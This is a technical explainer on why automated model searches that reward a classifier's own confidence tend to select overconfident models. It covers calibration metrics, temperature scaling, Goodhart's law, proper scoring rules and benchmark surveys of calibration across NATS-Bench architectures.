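# Using a classifier's own confidence as an objective in automated model search

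## What confidence measures and why a search would reward it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers also give each class a probability, and the probability of the top class is used as a measure of confidence in the prediction. Engineers usually build many versions of a classifier, which differ in architecture, training settings or prompt wording, and use a program to score them and keep the best. The obvious score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, but measuring it requires labelled data, which are inputs whose right answers have already been recorded. Confidence can be calculated from the classifier's outputs without labels, so some automated searches reward it, either alone or alongside accuracy. However, a search that rewards confidence may select classifiers that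 are confident even when they are wrong.

### From raw outputs to confidence

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes ends in K raw numbers, one for each class. These numbers, the logits, can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

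The softmax probabilities are all positive, sum to 1, and keep the order of the logits. Suppose a network distinguishes cats, dogs and foxes, and its logits for one image are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox, so the network predicts "cat".

In most of the literature, confidence means the top-class probability, here 0.665. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up, here 0.42. Entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, takes all the classes into account and is 0.83 for this image. With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when the classes are equally likely, so low entropy means high confidence.

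These measures usually agree, but not always. The predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same top-class probability, but the second is more confident by margin (0.4 against 0.2) and less confident by entropy (0.95 against 0.67). A search scores a whole model by averaging one of these measures over a data set, so the choice of measure can change which model ranks first.

### Calibration, the calibration gap and ECE

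Softmax guarantees that its outputs sum to 1, but nothing in the formula ties a value of 0.665 to how often such predictions are right. Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as the condition that, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct. For example, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right.

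Ten invented predictions show how to measure departures from this ideal.

| Prediction | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | yes |
| 2 | 0.60 | yes |
| 3 | 0.70 | yes |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes |
| 5 | 0.80 | no |
| 6 | 0.80 | no |
| 7 | 0.92 | yes |
| 8 | 0.94 | yes |
| 9 | 0.96 | no |
| 10 | 0.98 | yes |

Mean confidence is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.70, so the calibration gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is +0.09. A positive gap means the model is overconfident on average, and a negative gap means it is underconfident.

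The expected calibration error (ECE) looks at the same ten predictions in more detail. It groups predictions of similar confidence into bins, takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. With bins 0.2 wide:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
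|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 2 | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.09 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.10 |
| above 0.8, up to 1.0 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 | +0.20 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.27, three times the calibration gap, because it adds up absolute differences, whereas in the gap underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the others. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls comparisons of overall averages crude because of this cancellation. ECE has the opposite weakness, since it gives the size of the error but not its direction, which is what matters when the worry is overconfidence. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, discuss a signed version of ECE and suggest reading it alongside the ordinary one.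 Summing the signed differences gives the overall gap again (−0.09 + 0.10 + 0.08 = +0.09), regardless of how the bins are drawn. Their formula subtracts confidence from accuracy, so its sign is the opposite of the calibration gap's.

ECE also depends on the bins. If the bins above were 0.1 wide instead of 0.2, the same ten predictions would give an ECE of 0.39, because the correct predictions at 0.70 and the wrong ones at 0.80 would no longer share a bin.

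A classifier with a low ECE can still be a poor one. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives an example with ten pictures, seven of which show cats. A model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero but has learned nothing about telling animals apart. Similarly, a model can reach the lowest possible entropy by giving the same class a probability of 1 on every input. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) say such trivial solutions arise because neither ECE nor entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when a model states the true probabilities.

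By definition, mean confidence equals accuracy plus the calibration gap; in the example, 0.79 = 0.70 + 0.09. When a search finds a model with higher mean confidence than an earlier one, the increase may come from more correct answers, more overconfidence, or both, and mean confidence alone is not enough to tell which.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. A 5-layer network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that training minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower that loss further only by becoming more confident.

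As a remedy, they recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. This scaling has the following effect on the cat image above.

| Temperature T | Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.507, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.507 | 1.02 |

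The prediction is "cat" in every row. To choose T, one finds the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples not used in training. Adjusting this one number cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing its accuracy. The method is still widely used, and the scikit-learn software library now includes it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) showed in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising a classifier's temperature never lowers the entropy of a prediction. They also proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

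Temperature scaling is of limited use in a search without labels, because fitting the temperature T requires them. If the labelled set is so small that the model makes no mistakes on it, the best-fitting T falls towards zero and, as Mattei and Loureiro warn, the correction adds overconfidence instead of removing it. A temperature fitted on one kind of data can also fail on another. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of image distortion at five strengths each and found that temperature-scaled models had low ECE under mild distortion but much higher ECE as the distortion grew.

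If a single class scores highest on each input, changing the temperature can move confidence anywhere between 1/K and 1 without changing any predictions. A search that can vary anything that acts like a temperature can therefore raise a confidence score without improving accuracy.

### How an automated search works

An automated search repeatedly generates a candidate, scores it, stores the result, and uses the stored results to decide what to try next. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest score. *EvoX* (2026) describes searches driven by language models this way, with programs or prompts as the candidates. In other searches, the candidates are network architectures, combinations of training settings, or checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training.

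Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next candidate. Random search ignores earlier scores. Evolutionary search, where the search score is called fitness, alters and recombines the candidates that have scored best so far. Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation are common alternatives. All of these methods can go through many candidates. *pTNAS* (2024), on networks for tabular data, gives the example of six layers with five possible widths each, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures. For evolutionary searches with language models, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) counts the budget as the number of independent runs times the iterations per run, so three runs of 100 iterations produce 300 proposals, from which the search keeps the best.

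Scoring is often the step that takes the most computation. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) notes that fully training and validating every architecture takes so much computation that it limits how many a search can explore. Designers therefore look for proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the one that matters. Confidence is an attractive proxy for accuracy because computing it takes only a single pass of the data through a trained model.

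### Where confidence enters

In some searches, confidence is the only score. For example, a hospital may want to choose among several trained models for scans from a new machine before specialists have labelled any of the scans. It cannot compute accuracy, but it can rank the models by mean confidence or low entropy on the new scans. Researchers have used entropy this way to choose among checkpoints. The reasoning is that a model that has learned the relevant features will separate the classes clearly, while one that has not will spread its probability over several classes. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the candidates are about equally well calibrated on the new data.

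Other searches have labels but still add confidence to accuracy, typically as a weighted sum: search score = accuracy + w × mean confidence. A genetic algorithm for colorectal cancer uses a fitness function of this kind. The simplest reason to add confidence is to rank candidates with the same accuracy. Such ties are common because accuracy can take only 101 values on 100 labelled examples. A designer may also want decisive predictions, since a diagnosis at 0.51 is of little help to a doctor. The weight w needs to be chosen carefully because it can make the search favour a less accurate candidate. With w = 0.2, a candidate with accuracy 0.80 and mean confidence 0.75 scores 0.95, while one with accuracy 0.78 and mean confidence 0.95 scores 0.97. The search keeps the second candidate, which makes more mistakes and has a calibration gap of +0.17.

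Confidence can also serve as a training reward. The procedure then adjusts one model's parameters step by step to raise its confidence on unlabelled inputs, rather than choosing among finished models. This is appealing because every input supplies a reward and nobody has to write or check an answer. The hope is that the model's most probable answers are already mostly right, so that strengthening them does more good than harm. But if the image with 0.665 on "cat" actually shows a dog, ordinary training on the label would lower the probability of "cat", while a confidence reward would raise it because the reward depends only on which class is ahead.

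### Two kinds of uncertainty, and Goodhart's law

A classifier's confidence is easy to confuse with the uncertainty of the search algorithm itself. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to predict the scores of untried candidates, with an error bar on each prediction. It might predict an accuracy of 0.82, give or take 0.05, for an untested learning rate. That error bar concerns a candidate's score, and it shrinks as the search tries similar settings. A classifier's confidence of 0.97 in "cat" concerns one image, and it can stay at 0.97 however many candidates the search tries. A wide error bar is often a reason to test a candidate next, whereas a search that rewards confidence penalises a candidate for uncertain predictions. Only the classifier's confidence raises the problem of rewarding overconfidence. Both quantities can occur in one project,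 as when Ovadia and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to tune most of the classifiers whose confidence they then studied.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to lose its link to the goal once someone optimises for it. Even if confidence tracks accuracy well across a handful of ordinary models, it may track it poorly among models that a long search has selected for high confidence.

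One safeguard is to keep testing the proxy while the search runs. In *Janus* (2026), a language model writes small programs that score candidates using little compute, and the system uses the results of real evaluations to set the programs' parameters and choose which programs to keep. A search that uses confidence because it has no labels can't make this check, since it can't measure real accuracy.

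## Theory: why the most confident candidate is often the most overconfident

A search that returns the candidate with the highest mean confidence favors both accuracy and overconfidence. How much each contributes to the winner's lead depends on how much accuracy and calibration vary among the candidates, and on whether the two are correlated.

### What selecting on confidence does to accuracy

Write C for a candidate's mean confidence, A for its accuracy and G for its calibration gap, so that C = A + G. The covariance of A and G is positive if the more accurate candidates tend to be the more overconfident ones, and negative if the less accurate ones do. Suppose that A and G follow a joint normal distribution across the candidates. The average accuracy of candidates with confidence c then lies on a straight line:

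E[A | C = c] = mean A + b × (c − mean C), with b = Cov(A, C) / Var(C)

Since C = A + G, the numerator of that fraction is Cov(A, C) = Var(A) + Cov(A, G), and the denominator is Var(C) = Var(A) + Var(G) + 2 Cov(A, G). The corresponding slope for G is 1 − b, so a candidate with one more point of confidence has, on average, b more points of accuracy and 1 − b more points of overconfidence.

The more candidates a search tries, the further the winner's confidence tends to be above the average candidate's. The largest of 10 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

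If 100 candidates have accuracies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and uncorrelated calibration gaps with a standard deviation of 6, then Var(C) = 9 + 36 = 45, the standard deviation of C is 6.7 points, and b = 9/45 = 0.2. The winner's confidence is on average 2.51 × 6.7 = 16.8 points above the mean. One fifth of that lead, 3.4 points, is extra accuracy, and the other 13.5 points are extra overconfidence. If the average candidate is 80% accurate and has no calibration gap, the search typically returns a model with about 83% accuracy and a mean confidence of about 97%. Selecting on true accuracy would instead gain 2.51 × 3 = 7.5 points of accuracy. Selecting on confidence still improves accuracy on average, but in about one search in nine the winner is less accurate than the average candidate.

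A negative correlation can remove even this gain. With a correlation of −0.6, Cov(A, G) = −0.6 × 3 × 6 = −10.8, so Cov(A, C) = 9 − 10.8 = −1.8. The winner is about 0.9 points less accurate and 13.1 points more overconfident than the average candidate.

| Candidates | Accuracy gain when choosing by true accuracy | Accuracy gain when choosing by confidence, correlation 0 | Accuracy gain when choosing by confidence, correlation −0.6 |
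|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +4.6 | +2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | +7.5 | +3.4 | −0.9 |
| 1,000 | +9.7 | +4.3 | −1.2 |

The general condition follows from the slope. Selecting on confidence lowers expected accuracy when b is negative, which happens when

Cov(A, G) < −Var(A)

This happens when the correlation is below −(standard deviation of A)/(standard deviation of G), which is −0.5 in the example. A correlation cannot go below −1, so under this model selecting on confidence can do harm on average only if calibration gaps vary more than accuracies do. When the correlation is below the threshold, a longer search makes the result worse.

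Distribution shift can bring a search close to this threshold. If all candidates keep roughly the same confidence on new data while some lose more accuracy than others, each lost point of accuracy becomes a point of overconfidence. Cov(A, G) then equals −Var(A), and confidence has no relation to accuracy. Selecting for confidence does harm only if the less accurate candidates are also more confident, which can happen when some candidates have trained for too long on too little data.

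### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know a version of this problem from choosing among projects or investments. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the true value of the option with the highest estimate tends to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

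A choice can disappoint in this way and still be the best one available. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler reported that when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original figure was 0.22), but the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07, and that option is the best one 98% of the time.

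In a search by confidence, the calibration gap acts as the estimation error. Unlike ordinary sampling error, it does not shrink with more data. Averaging confidence over a million unlabelled images instead of a thousand gives a more precise value of C but leaves the gap unchanged.

Accuracy measured on a small labelled set also has sampling error. For a candidate that is 80% accurate, a test on 44 random labelled examples has a standard error of 6 points, the same as the spread of the gaps in the example with no correlation. Testing each candidate on its own 44 labelled examples would therefore pick a winner about as accurate as ranking by confidence on unlimited unlabelled data would. Using the same 44 examples for every candidate would usually do better, because unusually hard or easy examples affect all candidates alike.

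Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the average. In the example with b = 0.2, a candidate whose confidence is 10 points above the mean confidence should get a predicted accuracy only 2 points above the mean accuracy. This corrects the overestimate but doesn't change which candidate wins, because shrinking every estimate by the same positive factor preserves their order. The factor also depends on Var(A) and Cov(A, G), and estimating them requires labels.

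### Kinds of Goodhart failure

The normal model describes only one way a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure is the uncorrelated case above. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. The goal still improves, though by less than the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning can allow for the noise in advance.

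Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches candidates unlike any for which the link between proxy and goal has been observed. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. The normal model also fails at extremes. If the average candidate has a mean confidence of 80%, the formula gives the winner among 1,000 candidates a mean confidence of 101.7%, which is impossible. As confidence approaches 100%, C becomes nearly the same for all the leading candidates, and each one's calibration gap approaches its error rate.

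The most damaging extreme is a collapsed model, which with near-total confidence gives either the same answer to every input or arbitrary answers. If one candidate in 1,000 has collapsed, a search of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including at least one collapsed model, and a search of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. A collapsed candidate is more confident than almost any ordinary one, so the longer search is much more likely to return a useless model. In the uncorrelated normal case, by contrast, a longer search still raised accuracy.

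*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines how the shape of the noise affects Goodhart's law. It finds only a weak form of the law when the noise is normal. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are more common than very large true values, and the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Calibration gaps cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so they cannot follow a power law exactly, but a few collapsed models among many ordinary ones have a similar effect.

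Causal failure happens when an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which does not improve learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler case in language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned score may reward length, and selecting on that score then produces longer answers that are no better. In a classifier, the size of the logits plays the same role as the length of the answer.

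Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. A fixed set of classifiers includes no such party, but a supplier who knows that a buyer ranks models by confidence could make a model's outputs more confident before submitting it.

### Raising confidence by rescaling logits

For a classifier with two classes, confidence depends only on the difference d between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

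With logits of 1 and 0, confidence is 0.73. Multiplying both logits by 3, which is the same as using a temperature of 1/3, raises confidence to 0.95 without changing the decision. Multiplying the weights and offsets of a network's last layer by 3 triples the logits for every input. G then rises by the full increase in confidence, while A stays the same.

A search can find such changes even if temperature is not one of its options, because any training choice that enlarges the logits produces them. Guo and colleagues' account of overconfidence implies that longer training can have this effect.

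For example, candidate X might be right on 80% of inputs and always have a logit difference of 1, while candidate Y is right on 70% and always has a difference of 3.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.73 | −0.07 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

A search that selects for high confidence or low entropy picks Y, while a search that uses accuracy or log loss, which both require labels, picks X.

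### Proper and improper scores

Log loss exposes Y because it is a strictly proper score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) consider a forecaster who believes that the outcome follows a distribution Q. Let S(P, Q) be the expected reward for reporting P when outcomes follow Q. A score is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that no report has a higher expected reward than the true one. It is strictly proper if only the true report reaches that maximum. They treat scores as rewards, but most recent work treats them as penalties, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

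The difference shows up on a single ambiguous input. Suppose 70% of the images that look exactly like it show a cat, the rest show a dog, and a model reports probability x for "cat". The Brier score here is the squared difference between x and the outcome, which is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The last two columns of the table are penalties, so lower is better.

| Reported x | Confidence | Average probability on the true class | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
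|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

The Brier score and log loss are both best when the predicted probability is 0.7, the true value, but confidence is highest at 1 because it does not depend on the outcome.

The average probability on the true class also fails, even though it uses labels. If the true chance of a class is 0.7 and the classifier reports x, the expected score is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x, which is highest at x = 1. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, note that machine-learning researchers use this measure under the name mean probability rate. They show that the best report under it is always 1 if the true chance is above one half and 0 if it is below. Gneiting and Raftery find the same fault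 in the corresponding score for continuous quantities, which encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of the outcomes they already consider most likely.

Accuracy is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. It is proper because no report beats the true one, as the table shows. It is not strictly proper because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold a probability falls on, so reporting 0.7 rather than 1 doesn't improve the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that accuracy is not a proper score, a claim Brehmer and Gneiting had already rejected.

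This indifference matters when a search adds a bonus for confidence. If the search score is accuracy plus w times confidence, any positive w makes 1 the best report for the cat image, because raising the probability doesn't change accuracy. If the search instead minimises the Brier score minus w times confidence, the Brier penalty partly offsets the bonus. The best report is then 0.7 + w/2, which is 0.8 for w = 0.2 and reaches 1 at w = 0.6. Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar fault in the predictive model choice criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. It penalises the variance of a forecast as well as its squared error, so the best-scoring forecast is a single value with no spread.

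Gneiting and Raftery's theory also explains why confidence looks like a measure of quality. Each proper score has a function that gives the average score a forecast would earn if its own probabilities were correct. For accuracy, that function is the probability of the top class, or confidence. For the logarithmic score, it is negative entropy. Ranking models by confidence or low entropy therefore ranks them by how well they would do if they were perfectly calibrated. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines an overconfident expert as one who expects a larger score than they will receive. With accuracy as the score, the expected score exceeds the actual score by exactly G. Candidate Y is also overconfident under the logarithmic score, since its probabilities imply a log loss of 0.19 but its actual log loss is 0.95.

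### Minimum entropy on any candidate

Some systems compute entropy over the choice of candidate instead of over the classes. In a mixture-of-experts network, for example, a router sets the weight given to each of several sub-networks. Designers sometimes train such selectors to have low entropy so that they put most of the weight on one candidate. Shin and Shin (October 2026) proved in *The Arbitrary-Placement Problem in Entropy-Minimizing Selection, and a Residual-Entropy Formulation* that this objective does not favor good candidates over bad ones.

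In this setting, a selector gives each candidate a positive trust weight β. Each candidate has a score v that depends on its weight and falls to zero when the weight does, and only then. Dividing the scores by their total gives a distribution p_A over the candidates. The result follows from keeping any one candidate's weight above some fixed positive value while all the other weights shrink towards zero. The other scores then approach zero, the chosen candidate's share of p_A approaches 1, and the entropy H(p_A) approaches zero, its minimum. The proof does not depend on the chosen candidate's quality, so it applies equally to the best and the worst.

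The proof concerns the distribution over candidates, but a similar result holds for class probabilities. Unless classes tie for the largest logit, scaling up a classifier's logits drives the entropy of its predictions towards zero, whether its decisions are right or wrong.

Shin and Shin's correction subtracts the entropy of the trust weights themselves:

D = H(p_A) − H(p_β)

Here p_β is the weights normalized to sum to 1, and the selector minimizes D. If two candidates have equal trust and their scores are in the ratio 9 to 1, H(p_A) is 0.33, H(p_β) is 0.69 and D is −0.37. If all the trust moves to either candidate, both entropies and D become zero. Minimizing D therefore selects the first state, in which the scores are more concentrated than the trust, whereas minimizing plain entropy would select the second (0 against 0.33).

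Shin and Shin tested this on simulated problems with five candidates, one of them informative. With plain entropy, the final value of the objective was almost the same whether the optimisation started at the informative candidate or elsewhere (0.0047 against 0.0050). With D it was −0.364 against −0.013, a difference that a selector could use. In a second test, they removed 92% of the training images of one digit from a small set of handwritten digits. The selector identified the scarce digit in 94% of 80 runs with D and 78% with plain entropy.

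The correction has several limits. D equals zero whenever all the trust sits on one candidate, so, like plain entropy, it can't be used to separate good choices from bad ones when both are fully concentrated. Either of two conditions guarantees D ≤ 0. The simpler one was met in only 662 of 20,000 random test cases. The other, which requires the leading candidate to be far enough ahead of the rest, held at all 60 end points examined in the simulated and digit problems, but at none of the three in a video-prediction task. With only 2% of the scarce digit's images left, both objectives found that digit in 8 of 15 runs. In the video task, training on the part of the video that the selector favoured reduced error on bacteria, but a standard uncertainty-based method did better on human cells.

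The correction also depends on what the scores contain. In the digit test, the scores combined the number of labelled images in each class with a separate classifier's uncertainty, so much of their information came from labels. If the scores were the candidates' own confidence, the candidates' calibration gaps would carry over into D.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

No formula can, in general, determine a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Their result covers a classifier with labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from a new target, and it holds even with perfect knowledge of both distributions.

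An invented example shows the difficulty. A hospital's labelled scans come half from ill patients and half from healthy ones. A shadow appears on 90% of the ill patients' scans and 30% of the healthy patients' scans, and the classifier answers "ill" whenever it finds a shadow. At a new clinic, which has no labels, 84% of scans show a shadow. There are at least two explanations:

| Assumption about the new clinic | Accuracy of the shadow classifier | Accuracy of always answering "ill" |
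|---|---|---|
| Illness is more common, and produces shadows at the same rates as before | 88% | 90% |
| Shadows are more common, and indicate illness as reliably as before | 77% | 65% |

Both assumptions fit the labelled scans and the new unlabelled scans perfectly, but they imply different accuracies and different best candidates. The problem therefore affects ranking as much as estimation. When two candidates disagree about an input, only its label can show which is right.

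The first assumption is called label shift and the second covariate shift. Garg and colleagues show that either one is enough to calculate accuracy, if we know which applies. Without assumptions about the classifier, accuracy on the target is identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the available data, determine the probability of each label for each input. Those probabilities would give us the best possible classifier, so estimating a model's accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original problem.

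The same paper proposes Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). On the labelled source data, ATC finds the confidence threshold at which the share of predictions below the threshold equals the error rate. It then assumes that the same threshold works on the target, which is often true in practice, and estimates the target error as the share of target predictions below it. In tests on image and language data, ATC estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. With two classes, the rescaling trick doesn't affect ATC's estimate, because tripling a candidate's logits moves its threshold and its confidence scores together. The paper notes that ATC must still fail on some kinds of shift.

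### When confidence ranks candidates correctly

Confidence does not have to be calibrated to rank candidates well. If every candidate is overconfident by 10 points, ranking by confidence gives the same order as ranking by accuracy. Between two candidates, the less accurate one ranks higher only if its overconfidence exceeds the other's by more than the difference in accuracy. For example, if A is 4 points more accurate than B, A still ranks higher when B is 3 points more overconfident than A, but B ranks higher when that difference is 5 points.

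The table uses the normal model to show how quickly reliability changes with the spread of the gaps. It again assumes 100 candidates and a standard deviation of 3 points in accuracy. The last column gives the chance that confidence puts two randomly chosen candidates in the right order.

| Standard deviation of gaps | Correlation between accuracy and gap | Winner's accuracy gain | Pairs in the right order |
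|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +7.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 0 | +5.3 | 75% |
| 6 | 0 | +3.4 | 65% |
| 6 | +0.6 | +6.1 | 80% |
| 6 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 46% |

The fourth row combines widely varying overconfidence with a good ranking. This can happen when the more accurate candidates are also the more overconfident ones, because the gap then exaggerates real differences in accuracy instead of hiding them. Guo and colleagues' two networks followed this pattern, and confidence would have picked the more accurate one. How widely the gap varies among real architectures has to be measured.

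A search can keep the gap between confidence and accuracy similar across candidates by restricting what varies between them. Candidates that share an architecture, a loss function and a training length have fewer ways to differ in the size of their logits. Screening out candidates that give nearly every input the same class removes one form of collapse, although it does not catch models that give varied but arbitrary answers.

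Fitting a separate temperature to each candidate helps more. If it brings every calibration gap close to zero on the data of interest, C is close to A and the ranking is nearly correct. But a search with enough labels from that data to fit the temperatures could measure accuracy directly. Calibration is therefore most useful when the labels come from older data and the candidates' calibration carries over to the new data. Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted images suggest that expecting it to carry over is reasonable for mild shifts and increasingly doubtful for strong ones.

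## Surveys of trained models: how calibration varies across a search space

Whether confidence ranks candidates correctly depends on how much their calibration gaps vary and how those gaps relate to accuracy. Researchers can measure both by testing every network in a search space on labelled data. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of 117,702 networks this way.

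### The networks and the measurements

The networks come from NATS-Bench, a public collection of trained image classifiers with two parts. In one part, each network is built from copies of a small cell with six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, of which 6,466 are distinct. In the other part, the cell stays the same and the widths of five layers vary, with eight options each, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 networks. Each of the 39,234 distinct architectures has three trained versions, one each for the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (120 classes).

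Tao and colleagues used 102 measures. Ninety are binned measures such as ECE, calculated with between 5 and 500 bins, before and after temperature scaling. The rest include log loss and the Brier score. Most of the measures ranked the networks in much the same order as ECE did, so the findings below are not specific to ECE.

They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half of the pairs, as they would by chance.

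### Accuracy and calibration

Among the 1,000 most accurate networks on CIFAR-10, higher accuracy was strongly associated with lower ECE. There was no such relation among the top 4,000, and no clear pattern across all 6,466.

The strong relation at the top does not establish that a search by confidence would rank networks correctly. Confidence ranks two networks correctly only if the less accurate one's extra overconfidence is smaller than the accuracy gap between them, and a rank correlation between accuracy and ECE cannot show whether this is so.

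A set of searches in the same paper gives some indirect evidence. Tao and colleagues ran an evolutionary search, a local search and a random search over the architectures. The search score was either accuracy alone or a combination of accuracy A and ECE that they call the Harmonic Calibration Score:

HCS = (1 + β) × A × (1 − ECE) / (β × A + 1 − ECE)

A larger β gives more weight to calibration. These are the results for accuracy alone and for β = 3, with the sum of accuracy and ECE added in the last column.

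| Search score | Search method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Evolutionary | 93.91% | 4.20% | 98.11% |
| Accuracy | Local | 94.01% | 4.25% | 98.26% |
| Accuracy | Random | 93.52% | 4.15% | 97.67% |
| HCS, β = 3 | Evolutionary | 93.62% | 3.90% | 97.52% |
| HCS, β = 3 | Local | 93.57% | 3.91% | 97.48% |
| HCS, β = 3 | Random | 93.55% | 4.23% | 97.78% |

The last column is probably close to mean confidence, because a second measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error, nearly matches the ECE. It is computed by going through the predictions from least to most confident, keeping a running total of confidence minus correctness, and dividing the largest absolute total by the number of predictions. If a model is underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others, the total partly cancels. On the ten invented predictions in the first section,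 this measure is 0.15, while the ECE is 0.27. For the networks in the table, the two measures differ by at most 0.06 percentage points, so nearly all the errors must have the same sign. If the errors are due to overconfidence, as they were for Guo and colleagues' large network, the ECE equals the calibration gap, and adding it to accuracy gives mean confidence.

Under that assumption, confidence would have ranked these networks fairly well. The paper gives twelve results, one for each combination of three search methods and four search scores. In 56 of the 66 possible pairs, the result with higher accuracy also has higher confidence. But the twelve accuracies are within one percentage point of each other, and all the results come from searches that rewarded accuracy, so they don't show how confidence would rank weak networks.

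The table also shows that rewarding calibration achieved little. With β = 3, the evolutionary search lowered ECE by 0.30 points and accuracy by 0.29 points, while the random search did not lower ECE. HCS is nearly the opposite of a confidence bonus, because overconfidence reduces it. It also requires labels.

### Width

Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence to larger networks, but Tao and colleagues found this link only in some cases. Making the layers wider had a modest effect on ECE on CIFAR-10, but raised it from 3% to 8% on ImageNet16-120. Tao and colleagues suspect that the earlier link partly reflects survivorship bias, since researchers seldom study small architectures that perform badly.

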